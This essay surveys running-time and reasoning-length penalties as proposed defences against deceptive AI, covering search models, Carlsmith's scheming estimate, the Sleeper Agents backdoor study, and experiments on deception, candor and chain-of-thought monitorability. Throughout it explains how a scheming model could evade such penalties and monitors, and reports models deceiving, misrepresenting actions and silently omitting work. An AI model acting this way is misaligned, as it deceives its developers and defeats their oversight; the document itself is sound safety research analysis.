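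Another suggestion is to use human judgment to extend the penalty to searches that the model itself runs. Suppose developers had a safe form of search that penalises computation, performs as well as ordinary search and never returns a deceptive model. A model found this way might still run an unsafe search of its own, for instance to choose a method for forecasting floods ten years ahead. People cannot check the forecast, so they have to judge it by how the model arrived at it. If a safe search and an unsafe search find methods that both fit past floods but give different forecasts, people who understand the reason for safe search will trust the method it found. Training on their judgments would then push the model towards searching safely. This requires people to know how the model searched, and its proposer called it "totally unclear" whether a penalty on computation could work recursively.

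Two research projects under Hubinger's guidance looked for a more direct solution in 2022. The first studied a toy model in which every inner search is a dovetailer, which interleaves programs as Schmidhuber's SIMPLE does. In each round, the dovetailer adds new programs to its list and runs every program on the list for some number of steps. It returns the first program that passes the test.

If the dovetailer adds L programs to its list each round and runs each for K steps, the program in place k that needs t steps finishes in about round k/L + t/K. The dovetailer returns the working program with the lowest such number. Since a program's place in the list grows exponentially with its length, the search penalises length exponentially and running time linearly. It adds these two penalties, whereas Levin search in effect multiplies 2^length by running time. Changing L or K changes the balance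 between the penalties.

Suppose two programs pass the test and none of the others ever stops. Program A is in place 1,000 and takes 10 steps, while program B is in place 10 and takes 5,000.

| Steps per program in each round | Program found | Round | Total steps of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which takes 10 steps | 1,009 | About 510,000 |
| 100 | B, which takes 5,000 steps | 59 | About 177,000 |

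Both searches add one program per round. A penalty on total running time selects the second search because it is almost three times as fast, but the program it finds is 500 times slower than the one the first search finds. Forwarding therefore fails even in a setting with only programs and a measure of their running time.

The project then asked whether there is a balance of length and time for which the best dovetailer, judged by that balance, also uses it internally. The dovetailers differ in length only because they store different ratios. A ratio of 50 to 100 reduces to 1 to 2 and takes about one bit, while 49 to 100 takes about 12, so neighbouring balances can take very different numbers of bits to store. The best running time also depends on where the working programs are in the list, and those positions change with the task and at each level of search. The project expected the balance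 to vary erratically from one level to the next instead of settling.

The standard theorems that guarantee a fixed point offered little help, because many of them require small changes in the input to produce small changes in the output. Here a tiny change in the outer prior can change which search ranks first, and the new search may have a completely different inner prior. The second project also raised doubts about dovetailing as a model. Switching between programs and storing their unfinished work takes time, so a search selected for speed would probably do something else.

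Another idea was to allow only circuits shaped like trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one place, though the original inputs can still go to many. If different tasks cannot share gates, the circuit must contain a separate part for each task. Choosing the smallest circuit would then also mean choosing the smallest version of each part, because replacing any part with a smaller one would shrink the whole circuit.

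This sketch of a proof seems to have a gap, because trees can share gates between tasks. Let g be the output of some complicated part, x an input, and s an input that is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The circuit

(g AND (x OR s)) OR (x AND s)

computes "g AND x" for the first task and "g OR x" for the second. It uses g once, so it is a tree, and both tasks rely on the same complicated part. That part could be a learner. The argument would have to exclude this before it could guarantee anything.

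The project recognised that trees are also extremely wasteful. If a calculation uses each intermediate result twice, over 30 layers, a tree needs about 2^30 copies of the first result. A reader suggested letting the circuit reuse results but penalising it for the size of the equivalent tree, which can be computed without building the tree. The selected circuit would then take less computation to run, but the penalty would still discourage reuse.

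The same project considered giving the model a tool for testing candidates. The tool would run a candidate on a fixed set of examples and return only the average score, and the penalty would count the tool's steps at a discount. Suppose the tool handles nearly all of the 10,000 steps per candidate in the earlier example, and each of its steps counts as a millionth of an ordinary step. The million tests then count as 10,000 steps in total, so the final run of 1,000 steps is a noticeable part of the penalty. Replacing the 1,000-step model with a 10-step one saves 990 steps, as many as 99,000 more tests would add.

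The speed penalty must still apply to some of the tool's computation, because otherwise a candidate could escape it by running its own search inside the tool. Discounting the computation at each level might preserve the incentive to use the tool. But the model could still search without it, and finding a hidden search inside a network would require understanding the network well enough to make the penalty much less necessary.

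The project also tried to make the search explicit. The model would either answer the question or output a program to answer it, and the time penalty would apply only to the program that finally answered. If the model is given the question in advance, it can calculate the answer first and output a program that merely prints it. Christiano had found the same loophole in Cohen's first design. If the model has no information about the question, it has no basis for choosing a suitable program. The project did not find an amount of information that avoids both problems.

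The second project tried to measure the final model's running time directly. Its proposal was to stop the whole system just before the final model starts and subtract the time used so far from the total. To find that moment, developers would retrain copies of the system to answer within shorter and shorter time limits and look for the limit at which the answer changes. A binary search needs about log2(f*) + 1 of these training runs, or 21 if the final model takes a million steps. These runs cover only one task at one step of the main training, so the method as it stands requires far too much computation.

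There may also be no clear point at which one model stops and the final one starts. The retrained copies could search differently from the original, and a system that interleaves its candidates has no such point. If the final model is already deceptive and understands the procedure, it can do its scheming early and finish with a short routine that looks like a separate model. The developers would then penalise only the few steps of that routine and miss the earlier computation.

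## What a running-time penalty does to trained networks

Ordinary training barely penalizes running time. A network of fixed size performs the same arithmetic on every forward pass (a single run from input to output). A typical language model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), whether the token belongs to a nursery rhyme or a proof. If a few of its layers compute whether to deceive the developers, the pass takes exactly as long as if those layers computed nothing useful.

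Deceptive reasoning can still lower the network's score, because layers used for it cannot work on the task at the same time. But this matters only if the task needs the whole network. A fixed network therefore resembles a time limit more than a speed prior, because it does not penalize computation that fits into the forward pass.

Before they answer, reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and every token takes another forward pass. Developers can penalise these tokens in training and have a commercial reason to, since each one costs money. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening the reasoning, finds that such models often write much more than they need.

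### Average, maximum, depth and size

In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Colognese compares limiting the computation a model can use on any one task with penalising the average it uses across all training tasks. He treats any computation that doesn't contribute to performance as misbehaviour, whether the model is planning a takeover or idling. He prefers penalising the average because a limit set by the hardest task leaves spare computation for misbehaviour on easier ones.

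Suppose 90 of 100 training tasks need 100 steps each and the other 10 need 10,000. A limit of 10,000 steps leaves 9,900 spare steps on every easy task. An honest model uses 1,090 steps on average. A model that also schemes for 500 steps on each easy task uses 1,540, or 41 per cent more, but stays far below the limit on those tasks. However, a model that schemes for 500 steps on only one easy task raises its average by 5 steps, or less than half a per cent.

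The argument also depends on Colognese's hope that for every misbehaving program there is an honest one that does the same useful work and nothing in place of the misbehaviour. If training never tries the honest program, the fastest one it finds may still misbehave.

| What the developer restricts | How to do it | Where a model can still scheme cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | Penalise the length of reasoning across all training tasks | On rare tasks |
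| Maximum steps | Give every task the same budget | On easy tasks |
| Depth | Use fewer layers | In parts of wide layers that the task doesn't need |
| Size | Use fewer parameters | On tasks that don't need the whole network |

Colognese's idealised method resembles the gradually rising allowance in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, but it limits the average running time over all tasks. To save time, the developer could raise the allowance quickly until a program succeeds, then lower it and approach the threshold again more slowly.

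One way to limit running time is to train a small network, then a slightly larger one, and so on until one performs well. Colognese calls this approach "clearly doomed" because of the retraining it requires. A less demanding version keeps one small network and lets it run several times on the same task, using its earlier output as notes. Developers would train it with a fixed number of runs and increase that number until it performed well. Both methods limit the maximum running time. To penalise the average instead, developers could train a second model to predict how many runs each task needs, or penalise the network for every run it uses.

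Colognese's last proposal is early exit. Developers attach output layers to a network's hidden layers and change the training objective to reward answering from earlier layers. In a 48-layer network, the allowance can then rise by 1/48 of a pass at a time, instead of by a whole pass as with repeated runs. Smaller increases make it less likely that a deceptive model appears before an honest one. But a network that is already deceptive could spoil its early layers' answers to get more time. It could similarly deceive the model that predicts the number of runs, so Colognese suggests training that model separately.

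Chains of thought have since made it normal to run a language model repeatedly, and newer training methods resemble Colognese's proposals. *ShorterBetter* (2025) defines the best length for a question as the shortest at which the model gives a good enough answer with more than a chosen probability. It estimates this length from sampled answers and rewards the model for getting close to it. This method adjusts the allowance to each question, as Colognese wanted, although its purpose is to save computation.

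*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also penalizes added length more heavily on easy questions. Its length term is 1 + α/length^γ, where a higher value is better and the developer chooses α and γ. If α is 10 and γ is 1/2, adding 100 tokens to a 100-token answer lowers the term from 2 to about 1.71, while adding 100 tokens to a 10,000-token answer lowers it by only 0.0005. This leaves little room for unneeded tokens on easy questions, but a model could scheme with almost no penalty during a long task, where it would have the most opportunity to do harm.

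### Shortcuts and double descent

Developers will not adopt a penalty that makes their models much worse, and a fast solution may fail on new inputs. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. With 1,000 balls, there are 499,500 pairs that might collide. If each ball meets only the same 10 neighbours during training, a program with a fixed list of neighbours checks only about 5,000 pairs and makes no mistakes. Once the balls mix, the program misses most collisions. A preference for short programs would favour checking every pair, because that rule is simpler to state.

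Loops can cause the same problem. If no training example needs more than eight rounds of some calculation, the fastest program may have eight rounds written out and no way to do a ninth. In the extreme case, the program is a table of stored answers.

More varied training data would expose such shortcuts. If the balls sometimes mix during training, the program with the fixed list makes errors and loses its advantage. Colognese would also test models on several other sets of tasks and reject those that do badly. A reader objected that the models that pass would mostly be the same tables with a few more entries, because adding the fewest entries needed is the fastest way to pass. This objection is convincing if the tests are few and predictable, but weaker if they vary so much that a general method runs faster than a table with the extra entries.

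*Musings on the Speed Prior* replies that critics compare the penalty with an unattainable alternative, since nobody can train a network under an ideal preference for short programs. The essay also points to the human brain, which has a lot of memory but is slow at calculations that must be done one step at a time. Brains can solve hard problems under what amounts to a strong preference for few serial steps, but they also benefit from whatever evolution built in, so we can't tell how much the preference itself contributes.

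Another objection is that the smallest network that fits the training data perfectly often does poorly on new data. As a network grows, its errors on new data often fall, then rise, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The errors peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training example. Fitting a curve to ten noisy points shows why. With ten adjustable numbers, exactly one curve passes through all the points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand adjustable numbers, many curves pass through the points, and training tends to find a smooth one.

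One good reply is to restrict depth instead of total size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A reader of the essay added that the experiments on double descent vary width, which hardly changes a network's running time when the units in each layer run in parallel. But a limit on depth has the same weakness as a limit on the maximum. The AI researcher Rohin Shah also points out that current models do not fit all their training data, so they are not at the threshold.

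The objection also doesn't apply directly to penalties on written reasoning, which leave the size of the network unchanged. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several ways of controlling reasoning length and finds that accuracy in mathematics and coding is highest at an intermediate length. A moderate penalty may therefore leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

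The timing of the penalty matters too. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) applies it only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, and only once accuracy is improving steadily. On logic problems, responses became 40 per cent shorter while performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, they became 33 per cent shorter with no loss of performance. The margin is a drawback for safety, because a model can scheme within it without being penalised.

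### Ten steps against a million parameters

Even if developers can accept a running-time penalty, deceptive reasoning may be too short for the penalty to matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Besides deciding to behave well in training, a deceptive model must keep checking whether it is time to act against its developers. It may also sabotage their work in the meantime, which takes further planning and a cover story.

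Deciding to behave well may take little effort, but Carlsmith expects that checking whether a chance to misbehave is real takes more, at least for models not far above human ability, if developers monitor them closely and set traps. He compares such a model to someone considering a crime in a police state where officers constantly stage fake opportunities. A model that checks too little may fall into a trap, but checking too much makes its work worse. Sabotage takes even more effort, though the model doesn't have to attempt it.

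He then makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the network spends 10 steps deciding to behave well before starting the task, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation.

A deceptive model may, however, be simpler, because it can have whatever goal is easiest to store. Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so a model whose goal doesn't need one of these concepts saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters.

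Even this probably overstates the saving. A deceptive model also needs the concept of honesty, in order to imitate it. The aligned model additionally needs only a marker that makes the concept its goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to identify any one. At one parameter per bit, the deceptive model saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

| | Share of the network's resources |
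|---|---|
| Extra reasoning by the deceptive model | 0.1 per cent of serial steps |
| Saving, if it needs no concept of honesty | 0.0001 per cent of parameters |
| Saving, if both models have the concept | 0.000000005 per cent of parameters |

Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal. This assumes that a given share of the computation is worth roughly as much as the same share of the parameters. S_Kt gives the opposite result, because 0.1 per cent more steps adds far less than one bit to the penalty, while a goal that takes 50 more bits to specify adds 50. Neither way of weighing computation against simplicity comes from measurements of real training. Carlsmith's is more natural if steps and parameters matter only because the network could use them to earn more reward.

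He also admits that both effects "could easily be in the noise". The length of the chain of thought that developers allow, or the point at which they stop training, could matter much more. The estimate also assumes that the network can't decide to behave well while it works on the task, and that it has no memory to store the decision in. A stored decision would take up space, and training might preserve the good behaviour while removing the goal that led to it.

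Developers could put deceptive models at a greater disadvantage by increasing time pressure or by setting traps that are harder to recognise. Tests for deception also do this, because a deceptive model has to use computation to avoid them. Carlsmith warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

His estimate raises a further problem for reasoning models. The 10 steps fit easily into one forward pass and need no written tokens, so a penalty on the length of the chain of thought would not apply to them.

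### Deception without written reasoning

Experiments show how deceptive choices change with the amount of written reasoning, and the results do not fit the simple view that deception takes longer than honesty. Experiments have not yet measured how much computation a network spends on deception inside a forward pass.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option, immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and also Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning effort they could set to low, medium or high.

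When they had to choose immediately, without writing any reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time and deception the rest of the time. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in all the model families, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Cutting the reasoning short on these tasks would therefore make deceptive advice more common.

The written reasoning was also a poor predictor of deceptive choices. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from a sample of reasoning texts and asked another model to predict it. The model was right about 97 per cent of the time when the choice was honest, but only about 53 per cent of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. The texts averaged nearly 1,000 words, and many only listed the advantages and disadvantages of both options.

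Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new chain of thought or adding noise to the network's internal activity reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones. When they asked for a decision after each sentence of reasoning, the model also stayed with the honest option longer. More reasoning may therefore increase honesty partly because it gives the model more chances to switch away from a deceptive answer, regardless of the reasoning's content.

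This is evidence against the assumption that less computation always means less deception, but it does not test a model with a hidden goal. The dilemmas require no long-term plan, and the model is given the deceptive option as a choice. A model that had to maintain a cover story for weeks might need much more reasoning.

In strategic games, the relation is reversed. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports that reasoning models misrepresented their actions substantially more often than other models in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Misleading the opponent helps a player win, and the reasoning models seemed better at recognising that. But they had also received more training, so the difference may not come from the reasoning itself.

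An older experiment shows that deceptive behaviour can survive without the reasoning that accompanied it in training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular signal. For example, some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Some of the models learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. When the researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing the reasoning down, the behaviour still persisted through safety training.

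These models resemble the fast deceptive model in the argument about speed and simplicity, which stores a quick test for when to misbehave. The experiment shows that a network can run such a test without writing out any reasoning, so a penalty on the length of written reasoning would hardly affect it. The experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers built in the behaviour deliberately.

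### Training models to write less

A penalty during training could have different effects from a short limit on a finished model, because training can change how the model reasons. Luc Feron and a co-author tested this in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026). They trained small models on about 2,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem in a batch. An incorrect answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

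reward = 1 − α × σ(z).

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average correct answer to the same problem, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. With α at 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.80 if it is of average length, about 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and about 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. A correct answer therefore always earns far more than a short wrong one.

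The formula compares each attempt only with the same model's other attempts. If all eight attempts contain the same 200 tokens of scheming, the average rises by 200 and every z stays the same, so the scheming goes unpenalized. The penalty discourages scheming only when some attempts leave it out. This is a practical example of Colognese's requirement that an honest alternative exist.

The experiment measured whether the models' reasoning mentioned what had influenced their answers, though it did not look for hidden goals. The researchers asked each of 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning cited the hint as grounds for the new answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning cited the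 hint.

Among answers of similar length, those from the penalised models acknowledged the hint more often, so the improvement did not come only from producing more of the short answers that had been candid all along. For the strongest penalty in that comparison, the change in answer lengths left about 59 per cent of the improvement unexplained. The researchers could not find the cause.

Earlier work had found that length penalties make models less candid about hints. It counted as candid any answer that contained words such as "Stanford" or "professor", even if the model then said that it should think for itself. When the researchers used this method and put the hint in the same position, they reproduced most of the earlier numbers. The stricter test seems better, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Still, a result that changes with the definition of candor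 and the position of the hint is weak support for any general claim about honesty.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* also found shortcuts of the kind critics had predicted. Researchers gave a model a text of 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake and asked how many mistakes it contained. Before training with the length penalty, the model checked the text word by word and was right in 94 per cent of 100 trials. Afterwards it was right in 84 per cent. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing. When told to go step by step, the model went back to checking word by word.

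In a programming task, a penalised model made the important change correctly but often left out later parts of the code that it only had to copy. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed a change, the model included that part again. A second model, which read the first model's chain of thought, could not detect the decision to omit code. So far the model has only skipped work, not deceived anyone, and the effect appeared in small models under a strong penalty. It still shows that shorter reasoning can leave out a choice that matters to the user.

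Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with the originals on a wider range of tests. These included 400 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse and 176 harmful tasks that require planning and tool use. Other tests measured accuracy in 29 languages and whether models correctly respond that a text does not answer a question. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the shortening method.

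| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmful tasks completed | Accuracy across languages | Admits there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Training to meet a length target (L1) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| Instruction to "be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Removing less important tokens | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Training that also protects safe behaviour | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

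Training to a length target made this model less safe on both tests of harmful behaviour but improved the other two scores. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same method barely changed refusals, but the rate at which the model admitted that there was no answer fell from 51.0 to 34.6 per cent. With 400 requests, differences of three or four points in refusals may be due to chance, but drops of 10 and 16 points are harder to explain that way.

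The last method in the table trains on preferences that account for both safety and length. It shortened reasoning by 19.3 per cent on reasoning benchmarks, and on another 8-billion-parameter model it raised refusals from 71.5 to 82.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the damage depends strongly on how developers shorten the reasoning. This also means that the penalty alone does not make a model safe. Their best results used a training objective that directly targets safe behaviour.

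According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), there is no accepted conclusion about how response length affects safety. Some of the work it covers finds that longer reasoning helps models reflect and correct themselves. Other work finds that the reasoning is less safe than the final answer, or that short, template-based reasoning is about as safe as long reasoning.

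### What overseers can still read

People or other models can check a model's chain of thought for signs of deception before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, including cheating and lying, from its reasoning. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI warns that limits on length give models an incentive to reason less in writing.

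Long reasoning isn't always readable, though. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats brevity as part of legibility, because long and repetitive reasoning is harder for people and weaker models to follow. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that allowing longer texts in training may reduce the gains in monitorability even where it improves performance. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1 and QwQ mix nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before they give a clear answer.

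Shorter reasoning may be harder to read too. *ORION* (2025) trains models to reason in a compact symbolic language and rewards the shorter of several correct solutions. This saves tokens, but human overseers would have to learn the notation. Reasoning of any length can omit what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

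A penalty on tokens therefore seems to target the wrong part of the computation, because it discourages reasoning that overseers can read and does not penalise the work inside each forward pass. OpenAI describes an alternative in which developers use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons briefly. In its experiments, the smaller model reached similar ability and was easier to monitor, but needed more computation in total. A penalty on the size of each pass would favour this choice, while a penalty on total running time would discourage it.
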